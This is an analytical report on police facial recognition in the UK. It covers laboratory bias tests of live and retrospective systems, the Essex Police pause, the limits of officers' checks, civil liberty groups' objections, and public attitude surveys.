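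Lower thresholds produce enough errors to compare groups, and at those thresholds the software did much worse on Black women and on people in their twenties. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, about one Black woman in 375 would trigger a false alert. This rate is above the College of Policing's limit, so the laboratory judged the software not equitable at that setting, though it passed with a watchlist of 1,800. This suggests that a high threshold makes false alerts rare for everyone but doesn't fix the software's difficulty in telling people in some groups apart.

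The 89% recognition rate is probably higher than police would achieve in everyday use, because the laboratory asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they walked towards the cameras, and the weather was bright on every day of filming. Even in these conditions, recognition ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a wider gap than the one between ethnic groups.

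### Why Essex Police stopped

University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system by recruiting nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during an Essex Police deployment, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system missed about half of the people on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

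This bias was in the correct matches. If the system recognises Black people on the list more reliably, white people on the list are more likely to walk past unnoticed. Two people whom the police want equally then have unequal chances of arrest, but this bias does not send officers to innocent passers-by.

Essex Police paused their deployments after the study, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) made the pause public in March 2026. By 20 March, Essex was ready to resume with revised policies and updated software, according to a press summary, Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). The force believed the update had corrected the problem. The laboratory's results that month partly support this, since the new version recognised 91% of Black volunteers and 88% of white ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

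Essex Police (2026) wrote in May that neither of the two studies had found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". This fairly summarises the laboratory's results at a threshold of 55, but not at 50 or below, so Essex residents depend on the force keeping the threshold high. They also need accuracy figures for the software the force uses. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause* noted that a figure in circulation at the time came from the test of NEC's software, which Essex doesn't use. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of technology, had warned MPs against applying one system's results to another. He called the 2023 test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police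 use of facial recognition*.

Since the pause, Essex has reported no false alerts at a threshold of 55, which is better than the laboratory's figures predict. For 353,000 faces, those figures imply about 62 false alerts with a watchlist of 18,000, or six with a list of 1,800. A short watchlist could explain much of the difference, and the estimate could easily be wrong because it is based on seven errors. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026) says officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts, so the force presumably had only the pictures to check the other 30.

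### The bias in searches of stored images

In a retrospective search, anyone the software returns by mistake could become a suspect, even if they were nowhere near the crime.

The national system uses software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software by searching about 180,000 custody images for 401 volunteers. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The bias appeared when the right person was not in the database and the software should have returned nobody.

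At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. At 0.9 it returned no wrong people, but it found the right person less often, for 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly in its results "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The laboratory measured a success rate that high only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, where the differences between groups are large. At 0.7, 72% of searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else, compared with 8% for white men. Police make about 25,000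 searches a month, so the circumstances may be less limited than the *Summary* suggests.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold does lose some correct leads, but the laboratory's figures suggest a reasonable compromise. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut wrong results from 2.7% of searches to 0.2%, while the share of correct matches found fell only from 99.0% to 97.4%. The loss would probably be greater with blurred CCTV stills.

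The ICO learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Two police and crime commissioners, speaking for the APCC, their national association, said it seemed clear that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". The software was also old, and Cognitec's newer versions make far fewer errors on the groups it once handled worst, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An upgrade might therefore have removed much of the bias years earlier.

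### Is the replacement unbiased?

The new software that the Home Office describes as "without bias" comes from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Correct matches all scored 3,981 or higher and wrong ones all scored 3,051 or lower, so any threshold between those two scores gave perfect results for every group.

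Below that range, the new software also returned wrong people, and did so more often for some groups than for others. The table compares it with the old software at settings where both made mistakes. Their overall error rates differ, so the gaps between groups are more informative than the rates themselves.

| Group | Old software, wrong person returned (threshold 0.8) | New software, wrong person returned (threshold 2010) |
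|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 6.6% |
| White | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Aged 21 to 29 | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Aged 42 and over | 0.1% | 2.8% |

With the old software, the rate for Black volunteers was more than a hundred times the rate for white ones. With the new software it was about twice as high, and the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. This is an improvement, but the test did not show that the software is "without bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results said more carefully that there are settings at which the software shows "no significant demographic variation in performance".

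Those settings may not work as well in practice. The test photographs were mostly sharp and showed the whole face, whereas investigators often have only a CCTV still. The laboratory noted that police might have to adjust the threshold for poorer images. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains many more lookalikes. The test found no errors in 3,914 searches, but the true error rate could still be up to about 1 in 1,300. With a hundred times as many faces, that upper limit could rise to 1 in 13. The real rate may be far lower, but only a test on the full database with typical police images would show it. The Home Office plans to monitor the service in use, which could supply that evidence if it publishes the results by ethnicity, sex and age.

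### Bias in whom the police look for

Even perfectly fair software can produce unequal results if the police search for some groups more than others. The laboratory showed this with the old retrospective software at a threshold of 0.7. When it assumed equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly returned as the best match. When it matched the searches to national arrest figures, using the same software, their share fell to 9%, while that of white men rose from 4% to 29%.

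The watchlist has a similar effect on live facial recognition. People are most often mistaken for someone of their own sex and ethnicity, so a list with 6,000 Black faces gives a Black passer-by roughly three times as many potential lookalikes as a list with 2,000. Forces draw their lists largely from custody photographs, so if the police arrest Black people disproportionately, Black passers-by will face more false alerts, even with software that is equally good at telling everyone apart. The laboratory deliberately removed this effect by balancing its list of custody photographs, so its tests can't measure it.

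Location determines who gets scanned. More than half of the Met's deployments were in areas with a higher proportion of Black residents than the London average, according to research by Zoë Garbett that the London Assembly cited in a press release. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a figure just over half would be unremarkable if nearly half of London's areas are above the average. It also doesn't show whether the Met was simply following recorded crime. A better test would compare the hotspots the Met chose with the eligible ones it passed over.

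There is clearer evidence of unequal selection when officers decide whom to photograph. South Wales Police used facial recognition on their phones to check 257 adults and 14 children in 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, 24% were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there. Relative to arrests, officers were about two and a half times as likely to scan someone from an ethnic minority as someone white. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large. There may be an innocent reason, such as more visitors from elsewhere among the people who could not prove their identity, but better software would not change the figures. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing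 its approach.

### How much can an officer's check catch?

In London, officers spotted four of the ten false alerts from the pictures, or at least did not act on them, and discovered the other six only after stopping someone. In this small sample, the officers' check was good at preventing arrests but much less good at preventing stops. Checking may also get harder as the software improves, because when only one alert in 180 is false, as in 2025, officers have good reason to trust the system and are more likely to miss a mistake.

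According to Computer Weekly, South Wales Police said their use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest and had produced no false alerts for several years. Retrospective searches are riskier, because an investigator may act on a match days later, when the person is not there to show a passport.

A case in the United States shows how a wrong match can survive human checking. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his family. A facial recognition search had matched his old driving licence photograph to a poor-quality still of a man stealing watches from a shop. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out although she had only watched the CCTV footage and had not witnessed the theft. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the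 case.

The contractor's choice did not independently confirm the software's result. The software searches for faces that look alike, so when it is wrong, it usually returns a lookalike, and someone who then compares the two pictures is likely to make the same mistake. A second reviewer doesn't help much if all they have is the same pair of photographs. When Detroit settled Mr Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that came straight after one.

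British police already have a similar rule. In December 2025 the Home Office stressed that investigators must always look for other evidence before acting on a match from the national database. It said the police were confident that their training and procedures protected the public from the bias, and asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, to check.

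The inspectors' November 2026 report undermines that confidence. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes a reliable match less likely.

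The rule therefore protects people only where investigators know and follow it. The best protection is evidence unrelated to the suspect's face, such as phone records, fingerprints or a receipt from another town. An investigator who looks for such evidence first can clear a lookalike without arresting them.

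## Why do civil liberty groups call it intrusive and indiscriminate?

Civil liberty groups call live facial recognition (LFR) indiscriminate because the cameras scan everyone who passes, and intrusive because the software takes a biometric template from each face. They would object to it even if it never picked out the wrong person. They also argue that it deters protest, that its uses keep growing, and that the police should have waited for Parliament. Ministers and the police reply that the system deletes the data of people who don't match, that an officer makes the final decision, and that LFR finds wanted people. Deletion and human checks limit what can happen after a scan, but the groups mainly object to the scan itself.

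### Who used which words

On the day of the November announcement, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told BBC London that LFR was "an indiscriminate tool", as quoted in Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026). TechRadar attributed the phrase to "privacy groups".

The phrase "alarming escalation" is harder to trace. TechRadar put it in a headline, and Inside Croydon credited it to unnamed human rights groups describing the permanent cameras in Croydon. Big Brother Watch has used it about fixed cameras. In June 2026, Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, called the Met's plans for central London "a major escalation", according to Foot.

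Many people have called LFR intrusive, including the Court of Appeal judges who compared it with CCTV in 2020. Big Brother Watch also calls facial recognition on officers' phones intrusive, although it scans one chosen person at a time. A technology can therefore be intrusive without being indiscriminate, and the two complaints need different answers.

### Scanning people nobody suspects

In its submission to the Home Office consultation, Big Brother Watch cites the principle that people don't have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of a crime. It says LFR "reverses this protection" by subjecting innocent people to mass identity checks. Chaggar made the same argument in November, calling the scans "fundamentally un-British" because people in Britain are presumed innocent.

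The argument from police powers is stronger than the one from the presumption of innocence. An officer generally can't make a pedestrian give a name without suspecting them of something, so the argument is that police shouldn't be able to check that person's face with a camera either. The presumption of innocence is, strictly speaking, a rule about criminal trials, in which the prosecution has to prove guilt. Being scanned by an LFR camera isn't an accusation, and hardly anyone who is scanned ever has to prove anything.

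One answer is that the camera collects much less information than the officer would. It checks only whether a passer-by's face resembles one on the watchlist, not who the person is. But an officer who stopped everyone on a high street would soon run out of time, and people would complain. The Croydon cameras scanned nearly 5,000 faces an hour, and most people probably barely noticed. Checking a whole crowd used to be impractical, which protected people's privacy even without a law.

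The police also point out that the system deletes the template immediately if there is no match. In its consultation response, Liberty accepts that this is good practice and wants the law to require it. Deletion stops the police from using templates to build a record of where innocent people go, which would be a much more serious intrusion than a single scan.

Deleting the data doesn't answer the objection to being scanned, because the system has to compare a face before it can delete anything. If officers searched every bag at a station and kept no notes, they would still have searched the bags. A live facial recognition scan is much less of an imposition than a bag search, and the Court of Appeal thought its effect on each passer-by was negligible. That small effect is a better defence of the scan than deletion, although it depends on the data being deleted.

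Liberty is also wary of relying on police policy alone because, it says, the Police National Database still holds custody photographs of people the police arrested but never charged, nearly a decade and a half after the police should have deleted them. LFR deletes templates automatically, so the same failure is less likely, but the example still supports making deletion a legal duty.

Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, also defended the technology in the Home Office announcement, stressing that a "real police officer" makes the final decision. This matters to anyone who fears that a computer will order arrests, but the officer decides only what to do about an alert, after the cameras have scanned everyone. Even with this check, Shaun Thompson had to prove who he was although officers doubted the match.

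### Does finding wanted people justify the scans?

The strongest reply is that LFR finds people whom the police would otherwise have missed or taken much longer to find. Shabana Mahmood called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals "since DNA matching". People can agree with this argument and still think the scans intrude on privacy. In London in 2026, the police made one arrest for about every 3,100 faces scanned, and many people would accept 3,100 negligible intrusions to catch one wanted person.

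Big Brother Watch argues that indiscriminate mass surveillance "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights", however many arrests it produces. On this view, the harm is a change in public life for everyone rather than the sum of many tiny intrusions, because people can no longer expect to be anonymous in the street.

Liberty says that "necessity is not the same thing as utility", so the police have to show that a less intrusive method would not have worked. The arrests in London show that live facial recognition is useful, but without figures on how many of those people officers would have found anyway, the arrests don't show that it was necessary.

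It can also be hard to avoid the cameras, although the College of Policing's guidance refers to a right not to walk into the zone of recognition. Forces put up signs and announce deployments online, but Liberty found that one announcement, which the police in Croydon posted on X on the day of a deployment, had only 350 views two days later, so few people can have used it to plan a route around the cameras. Signs on the street reach more people, but they don't help someone whose only route to a hospital or school passes the cameras.

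### Is a face template like a fingerprint?

Chaggar said that a biometric check of someone's identity was as sensitive as "giving away your fingerprints or your DNA". Big Brother Watch argues in its submission that faces are hard to hide and nearly impossible to change. The group also cites the High Court's 2019 finding that facial biometric data are "of an intrinsically private character".

Supporters of LFR use the same comparison. Basu described it as a step change "in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA". But police normally take fingerprints and DNA from people they have arrested, under rules Parliament made for the purpose. If LFR belongs in that tradition, its supporters need to explain why police should be able to take templates from everyone on a shopping street.

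The comparison with DNA has limits for the critics too, because DNA can reveal health risks and family relationships, while a face template is of little use outside the software that made it. The Court of Appeal placed live facial recognition between photography and stored fingerprints, which seems about right for a template kept only for a moment, though a stored template would be closer to a stored fingerprint.

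Live scanning is also getting harder to separate from ordinary filming. Police can run a still from a CCTV camera through a retrospective facial recognition search weeks later, so someone who walks past one may be less anonymous than they think. This weakens the claim that LFR is uniquely intrusive, but it hardly reassures anyone worried about facial recognition in general.

In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights supported the groups' view in *Glukhin v Russia*, a case about a peaceful protester whom Russian authorities had identified with facial recognition. As Liberty notes, the court said live use requires "the highest level of justification". This standard doesn't rule out all use.

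### Will people stay away from protests?

Liberty opposes any use of LFR at protests. It argues that people who demonstrate against those in power often have good reasons to remain anonymous, and that the police have a duty to help peaceful protests take place. It also cites 2024 United Nations guidance that police should not use digital technology to identify people at protests.

Big Brother Watch gives several British examples of LFR at or near protests, including the demonstration in Cardiff that led to the Bridges case, the 2023 British Grand Prix at Silverstone, where police were concerned about climate activists, and the coronation of King Charles. Hungary has passed a law that lets police use the technology to identify people at LGBT events. British police have no such aim, but the Hungarian law shows why protesters might worry about how a future government would use the same cameras.

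The main British evidence that LFR deters people from attending events is a survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises on policing in the capital. In 2019, 38% of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew the police were using LFR. But people don't always do what they tell a survey, and the question was about events in general rather than protests. The cameras scanned about 293,000 faces at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, so they don't keep everyone away. A carnival is a poor guide to protests, though, because carnival-goers seldom fear that the police will take an interest in their opinions.

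The Met responds that an officer must consider this risk before a deployment and can refuse or change it. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the April judgment, calls this "a real and effective safeguard". But the officer must weigh an effect nobody can observe, since people who stay at home don't appear in any police record. The Met could make the safeguard more convincing by publishing how often officers have refused or changed a deployment because of this risk.

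Immediate deletion does little to reassure protesters either, because they don't know whether they are on the watchlist and so can't be sure the system will delete their data. Someone with an old conviction or a friend under investigation might decide not to attend.

### Growing lists and new uses

Critics also expect the police to use LFR for more and more purposes. Liberty compared the Met's first ten deployments of 2026 with the first ten of 2025 and found that the average watchlist had grown by almost 2,000 people, or roughly 13%. In 2025, every list had between 14,919 and 16,883 names. Liberty points out that list sizes hardly varied between Woolwich and Wembley, on opposite sides of London.

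If the Met chose names mainly for their connection to a place, the lists would probably vary more in size. But similar sizes don't prove that the Met uses the same names everywhere or breaks its own rules. Its policy allows it to look for people wanted by the courts at any crime hotspot, and these people could make up much of every list. Liberty's figures are therefore better evidence that the policy is broad than that officers ignore it.

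Liberty Investigates revealed in December 2025 that the lists have also included hundreds of children, some as young as 12. The police could not say exactly how many there were, or why each was on a list. Some may have been missing or in danger, which could justify looking for them, but nobody outside the police can tell without knowing the reasons. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said the numbers might mean the police were taking too little care.

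Big Brother Watch also objects to the Met's definition of serious crime, which covers any recordable offence for which an adult could go to prison for a year or more. Theft carries a maximum sentence of seven years, so the definition includes many offences that most people would not call serious.

The next use of LFR may be immigration enforcement. The Guardian and Liberty reported on 4 November, the day ministers promised limits on the police, that the Home Office planned to use LFR in a large expansion of immigration enforcement (Harkness, 2026, *Britain's facial recognition drive is turning sinister*). The plans followed a trial at the ferry port in Holyhead, north Wales.

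It is fairly clear why police might extend LFR to more people. Once the cameras are running, adding a name to the watchlist takes almost no extra effort. The High Court reasoned in April that extra names cause no further intrusion for innocent passers-by. An officer who accepts this has little reason to leave anyone off, apart from the risk of more false alerts.

The uses don't always grow, however. The Met removed some broad categories from its watchlists in 2024, after Mr Thompson and Ms Carlo had begun their case. Sarah Jones also seems to take the worry seriously. She told BBC London that people's concerns were about how "far and wide" the technology would go and "what could it become", and said the law would set out what the police could and couldn't use it for. This would address the worry much better if Parliament had to approve each new purpose than if ministers or chief constables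 could add purposes themselves.

### Cameras first, law later

Privacy International (2026), a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, objects that facial recognition has spread across the UK "in the absence of a legal framework". Liberty makes the same complaint. Big Brother Watch fears that the expansion is already a "fait accompli", because the Home Secretary announced the largest-ever rollout while the consultation was still open.

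Parliamentary committees and local councils have raised concerns too. In 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended an immediate moratorium on police use of LFR. In January 2024 the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked for a framework authorised by Parliament. Councils in Haringey, Newham, Islington and South Oxfordshire have passed motions calling for bans, although the motions don't bind the police.

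The police reply that the courts have approved their use of live facial recognition. After the April judgment, the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called its use of the technology "lawful and supported by strong safeguards" (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The Met won, but only on whether its policy was clear enough. Page (2026) wrote in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the ruling was nevertheless strengthening the case for wider use and more investment.

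A court victory also doesn't settle who should have made the decision. The groups complain that chief constables and ministers chose to scan millions of people without asking Parliament, and that remains true even if the choice was lawful. The Home Office now says the existing rules are a "patchwork" and need replacing with clear laws, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss. In fairness to the police, Parliament has had about ten years to legislate, and officers don't normally wait for an Act before they use new equipment.

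Big Brother Watch also calls Britain "an outlier in the democratic world". That is fair in comparison with the European Union, whose AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for certain serious purposes. But member states may not always comply with the Act. Big Brother Watch says that Hungary's law on LGBT events breaches it.

The promised law has not yet been passed, but ministers have already paid for new vans and forces have trained officers to use them. A strict law would now mean giving up equipment and arrests that the police have come to rely on, so MPs may find it harder to pass than they would have in 2016.

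### The letter to Nottinghamshire Police

Because each force decides for itself whether to use LFR, campaigners have to take their objections to one force after another. In August 2026, eight groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police about its proposed rollout and called for an immediate halt, according to Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*. The signatories were:

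- Big Brother Watch, Liberty and Statewatch
- the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group
- Open Rights Group, its nearest British equivalent
- Defend Digital Me, which campaigns on children's data
- Race Equality First, a racial equality charity
- StopWatch, which campaigns for fairer use of stop and search

They raised six concerns, the first about the force's statement in July that facial recognition is "just another tool to fight crime". Collings calls live facial recognition "incredibly intrusive" and "a major escalation of surveillance that treats everyone as a suspect by default".

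The groups have the stronger argument, at least on the law. After the Bridges judgment, a force can't treat LFR as ordinary equipment, like a new radio. But "a suspect by default" is an exaggeration. Although police check everyone because they suspect a few, they don't record passers-by as suspects or question them unless the system raises an alert.

### How the groups reacted in November

The government's promise did not satisfy Big Brother Watch. In her BBC interview, Chaggar complained that facial recognition had spread to stations, shops and supermarkets while the Home Office considered the consultation responses. According to Rhodes, she said thousands of people had objected to the technology. She agreed that everyone wants serious criminals off the street, but said LFR "puts the burden of policing on law-abiding citizens".

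Most of the groups' criticism was about the technology rather than the proposed safeguards. A watchdog and a code of practice might lead to shorter watchlists and better testing, but the cameras would still scan everyone who passes them.

The Home Office's announcement quoted no civil liberty group, and the people it did quote were much more positive. Besides Basu, they included Dal Babu, a former chief superintendent at the Met, who called facial recognition "a valuable tool" and strongly welcomed the commitments. The others were the director of PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, and a director of techUK, which represents technology companies.

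### A ban or a pause?

Calls to stop LFR can mean a permanent ban or a pause until Parliament passes a law. Gikay (2026), in a Brunel University response to the consultation, made this distinction and linked Big Brother Watch with a moratorium, based on a 2020 briefing. The group now goes further, saying in its submission that the law should explicitly prohibit LFR and that Britain should at least adopt the EU's limits. It has also asked for shorter-term measures, such as a pause during the consultation.

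Liberty also wants a ban by default, but with exceptions for serious needs and independent approval for each use. It wants a complete ban only at protests. Until there is a law, Hart says, the Met should "pause their use of the technology, not expand it". Groups with different long-term aims can therefore sign the same letter asking a force to stop now. Computer Weekly reported in June that digital rights groups had also sent the Home Office a joint list of the minimum protections they would accept in the new law.

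If groups ask only for a pause until there is a law, ministers could meet that demand by passing even a very permissive law. The police could then resume using the same cameras on a firmer legal basis than before. The risk of getting such a law may be why Liberty and Big Brother Watch also say what a law should contain.

At the rate of arrests in London up to mid-October 2026, a one-year pause would mean about 1,900 fewer LFR arrests, although officers would catch some of those people in other ways. It would also spare Londoners about six million scans. Whether the pause seems worthwhile depends on whether someone regards a scan as trivial or thinks the police have no business checking innocent people. A pause that began now and lasted until new rules took effect would probably run well into 2027.

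## What does the public think?

Most people in England and Wales accept police use of facial recognition, at least some of the time. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 64% supported it and 11% opposed it. But only 14% supported it strongly, and approval of live facial recognition (LFR) varied widely with the place and the crime. In November 2026 Sarah Jones said that people "by and large" support the technology but want more assurance about safety and privacy, TechRadar reported. Her claim about general support fits the survey, but her description of people's reservations understates how much support depends on where and why the police use the cameras.

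### What the consultation can show

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses to its consultation and another 588 by email, according to EconoTimes. It rightly did not treat them as representative of public opinion. Anyone could respond, so the answers came from people and organisations that had heard of the consultation and cared enough to reply. Liberty's *Facial recognition* page set out the group's views on the questions and urged supporters to take part. techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025) invited comments from technology companies for one joint response, which could count as a single reply, just as one person's would.

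Consultation totals can badly misrepresent public opinion when one side is more likely to reply. If 11% of the public oppose facial recognition, as in the survey, and they are ten times as likely as everyone else to respond, they would send about 55% of the replies. Police forces and suppliers could also bias the totals the other way by responding in large numbers.

The Home Office concluded that the public supported a specific law but had "differing views" on what should be in it. Liberty wants a law to restrict the police, while techUK's members, some of whom presumably sell the technology, want clear and consistent rules. This support for a law therefore doesn't help ministers much in deciding how strict to make it.

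In its press release, the Home Office went further and said the consultation had highlighted "strong support" for the use of facial recognition. But the department itself considers the replies unrepresentative, so they can't show strong public support. In the consultation paper a year earlier, the Home Office had said more carefully that the public supported police use "if it is used with the necessary safeguards". Some of the critics' claims are also imprecise. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said thousands of people had objected to the technology, but the consultation drew only 1,849 responses, so she may have been counting signatures on petitions.

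### How the Home Office survey worked

The survey is much better evidence because the researchers chose whom to ask. According to the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), they invited 9,676 members of a panel recruited from a sample of home addresses, and 40% took part. They included extra people from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, where the police have used LFR for years, then weighted the answers to match the population. After weighting, the results are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 2,706 people, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

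Respondents answered online between 6 and 24 January 2025. Only 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition, and 34% had never heard of officers using it on their phones. Many were therefore judging the technology from the few sentences about it in the questionnaire.

For LFR, those sentences described a police van scanning people as they passed and comparing their faces with a watchlist. The system alerts an officer to a possible match with a suspect, and the officer "reviews the match and approaches the individual". The description didn't say how often the system is wrong or that data on people who don't match is deleted. Including the first might have lowered support, and including the second might have raised it. This scenario mentioned only suspects and a second covered vulnerable people, but neither covered people on a watchlist who are obeying a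 court order.

| Use described | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect pictured at a crime scene | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% |
| LFR van looking for vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| LFR van looking for suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Officer photographing one person with a phone | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% |

The Home Office adds the first three columns together and reports that 88% find LFR acceptable for locating suspects. That total includes anyone who would allow it only after a terrorist attack, a view close to Liberty's position of a ban with narrow exceptions. The 59% who thought it always or usually acceptable are a fairer measure of support for routine use.

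Phone checks were the least popular, although they involve only one person, whom the officer already has grounds to approach. If people objected mainly to indiscriminate scanning, they should have preferred phone checks to scanning from a van. Perhaps they found it easier to imagine an officer pointing a phone at them, or were wary of phone checks because they were so unfamiliar.

More people supported phone checks when the survey gave a reason for them. While 50% approved of the checks in general, 57% approved if a person refused to give their details, which was the least popular of the circumstances listed. Support rose to 73% if the person posed a risk of harm to themselves or others.

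### Which places and which crimes

The survey also asked where LFR would be acceptable.

| Place | Share who found LFR acceptable there |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Large sporting events | 68% |
| Protests and demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Hospitals | 44% |
| Schools | 38% |
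| Around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

People chose from a list, so someone who didn't pick residential streets may have been unsure rather than opposed. Still, the public is clearly most willing to accept the cameras where it expects danger or is used to security checks, and least willing where people live, study or worship. In its policy, the Met already tells officers to take particular care near schools and places of worship.

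The local crime rate also mattered, with 79% thinking LFR always or usually acceptable in a high-crime area, compared with 36% in a low-crime area. This is relevant to the Met's hotspots because most people could see the ones in quiet parts of London as low-crime areas.

People were slightly more willing to accept the cameras at protests than on high streets, even though campaigners regard protests as the worst place to use them. This result is a poor guide for legislators because the right to protest exists partly to protect people whose views the majority dislikes, and the people who would tolerate cameras at a demonstration may not be the ones who attend it.

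Support for LFR was highest for terrorism, murder and sexual violence, but most people also accepted it for fraud and antisocial behaviour. Of the 306 respondents who had said that police should never use it to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when they saw a list of offences, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. About 3% of the whole sample opposed LFR whatever the crime.

That result weakens the claim that the public backs a total ban. But people asked about murder suspects are likely to think about the murderer rather than the thousands of others the cameras would scan to find him.

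Two-thirds of respondents said LFR would not affect whether they entered an area. Another 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4% would avoid it completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. These figures suggest less avoidance than the 2019 London survey, in which 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events with LFR. However, the London figure is for a much younger group and concerns events only.

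### Who is less convinced

White people, heterosexual people and those aged 55 and over were more likely to support police use of facial recognition. Men, Black people, graduates, people aged 16 to 34 and people who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority sexuality were more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were also more likely to say they would avoid an area with LFR. The Home Office warns that these characteristics may not have caused the differences. For example, age could explain part of the gap between ethnic groups, because ethnic minority populations are younger on average.

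The survey gives ministers little reason to expect opposition to fade as people learn more about the technology. Men, Black people and graduates were more likely both to have heard a lot about police use and to oppose it. But people aged 55 and over had also heard more than average, and they were the most supportive age group, so greater awareness did not go with greater opposition in every group.

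Support for LFR varied widely with trust in the police. It was 81% among people who trusted them completely, 46% among those who did not trust them very much, and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Even in this last group, only 39% were opposed, and about 31% were neutral or unsure. A police scandal unrelated to cameras could therefore reduce support for LFR.

People's worries differed somewhat from those that dominate the public debate. The most common, which 68% chose from a list, was that somebody would misuse or hack the technology. Wrongful identification came next, at 49%, and only 20% were concerned about bias. The figure for bias may be out of date, because the survey took place eleven months before the Home Office released test results showing bias in searches of the Police National Database.

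Three-quarters of respondents said that facial recognition made it easier for police to catch criminals, but only 23% said that it made them feel safer.

### How the question changes the answer

Other surveys give higher or lower figures, mostly because their questions differ. YouGov questioned 4,109 UK adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), the first national survey on the subject. The Home Office cites it as showing that around 70% supported police use in criminal investigations. The Nuffield Foundation, the charity that funds the institute, announced the survey under the headline *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. Both descriptions can be accurate, since people often support a police power and want limits on it.

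More recent polls show the same mixture. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports a poll of 970 adults in England and Wales, taken in February 2026, shortly after the government announced 40 more vans. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reports an Opinium poll from May.

| What the survey asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
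| Whether facial recognition is beneficial for policing | 91% said yes | Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes (2025), cited by the Home Office |
| Support for facial recognition in policing | 64% for, 11% against | Home Office |
| 40 new LFR vans "to identify wanted criminals" | 64% for, 17% against | Ipsos |
| LFR vans looking for suspects | 59% said always or usually acceptable | Home Office |
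| LFR in low-crime areas | 36% said always or usually acceptable | Home Office |
| Fear that LFR will wrongly implicate them | More than 60% | McDonald |
| LFR as a step towards a surveillance state | Almost 60% agreed | McDonald |

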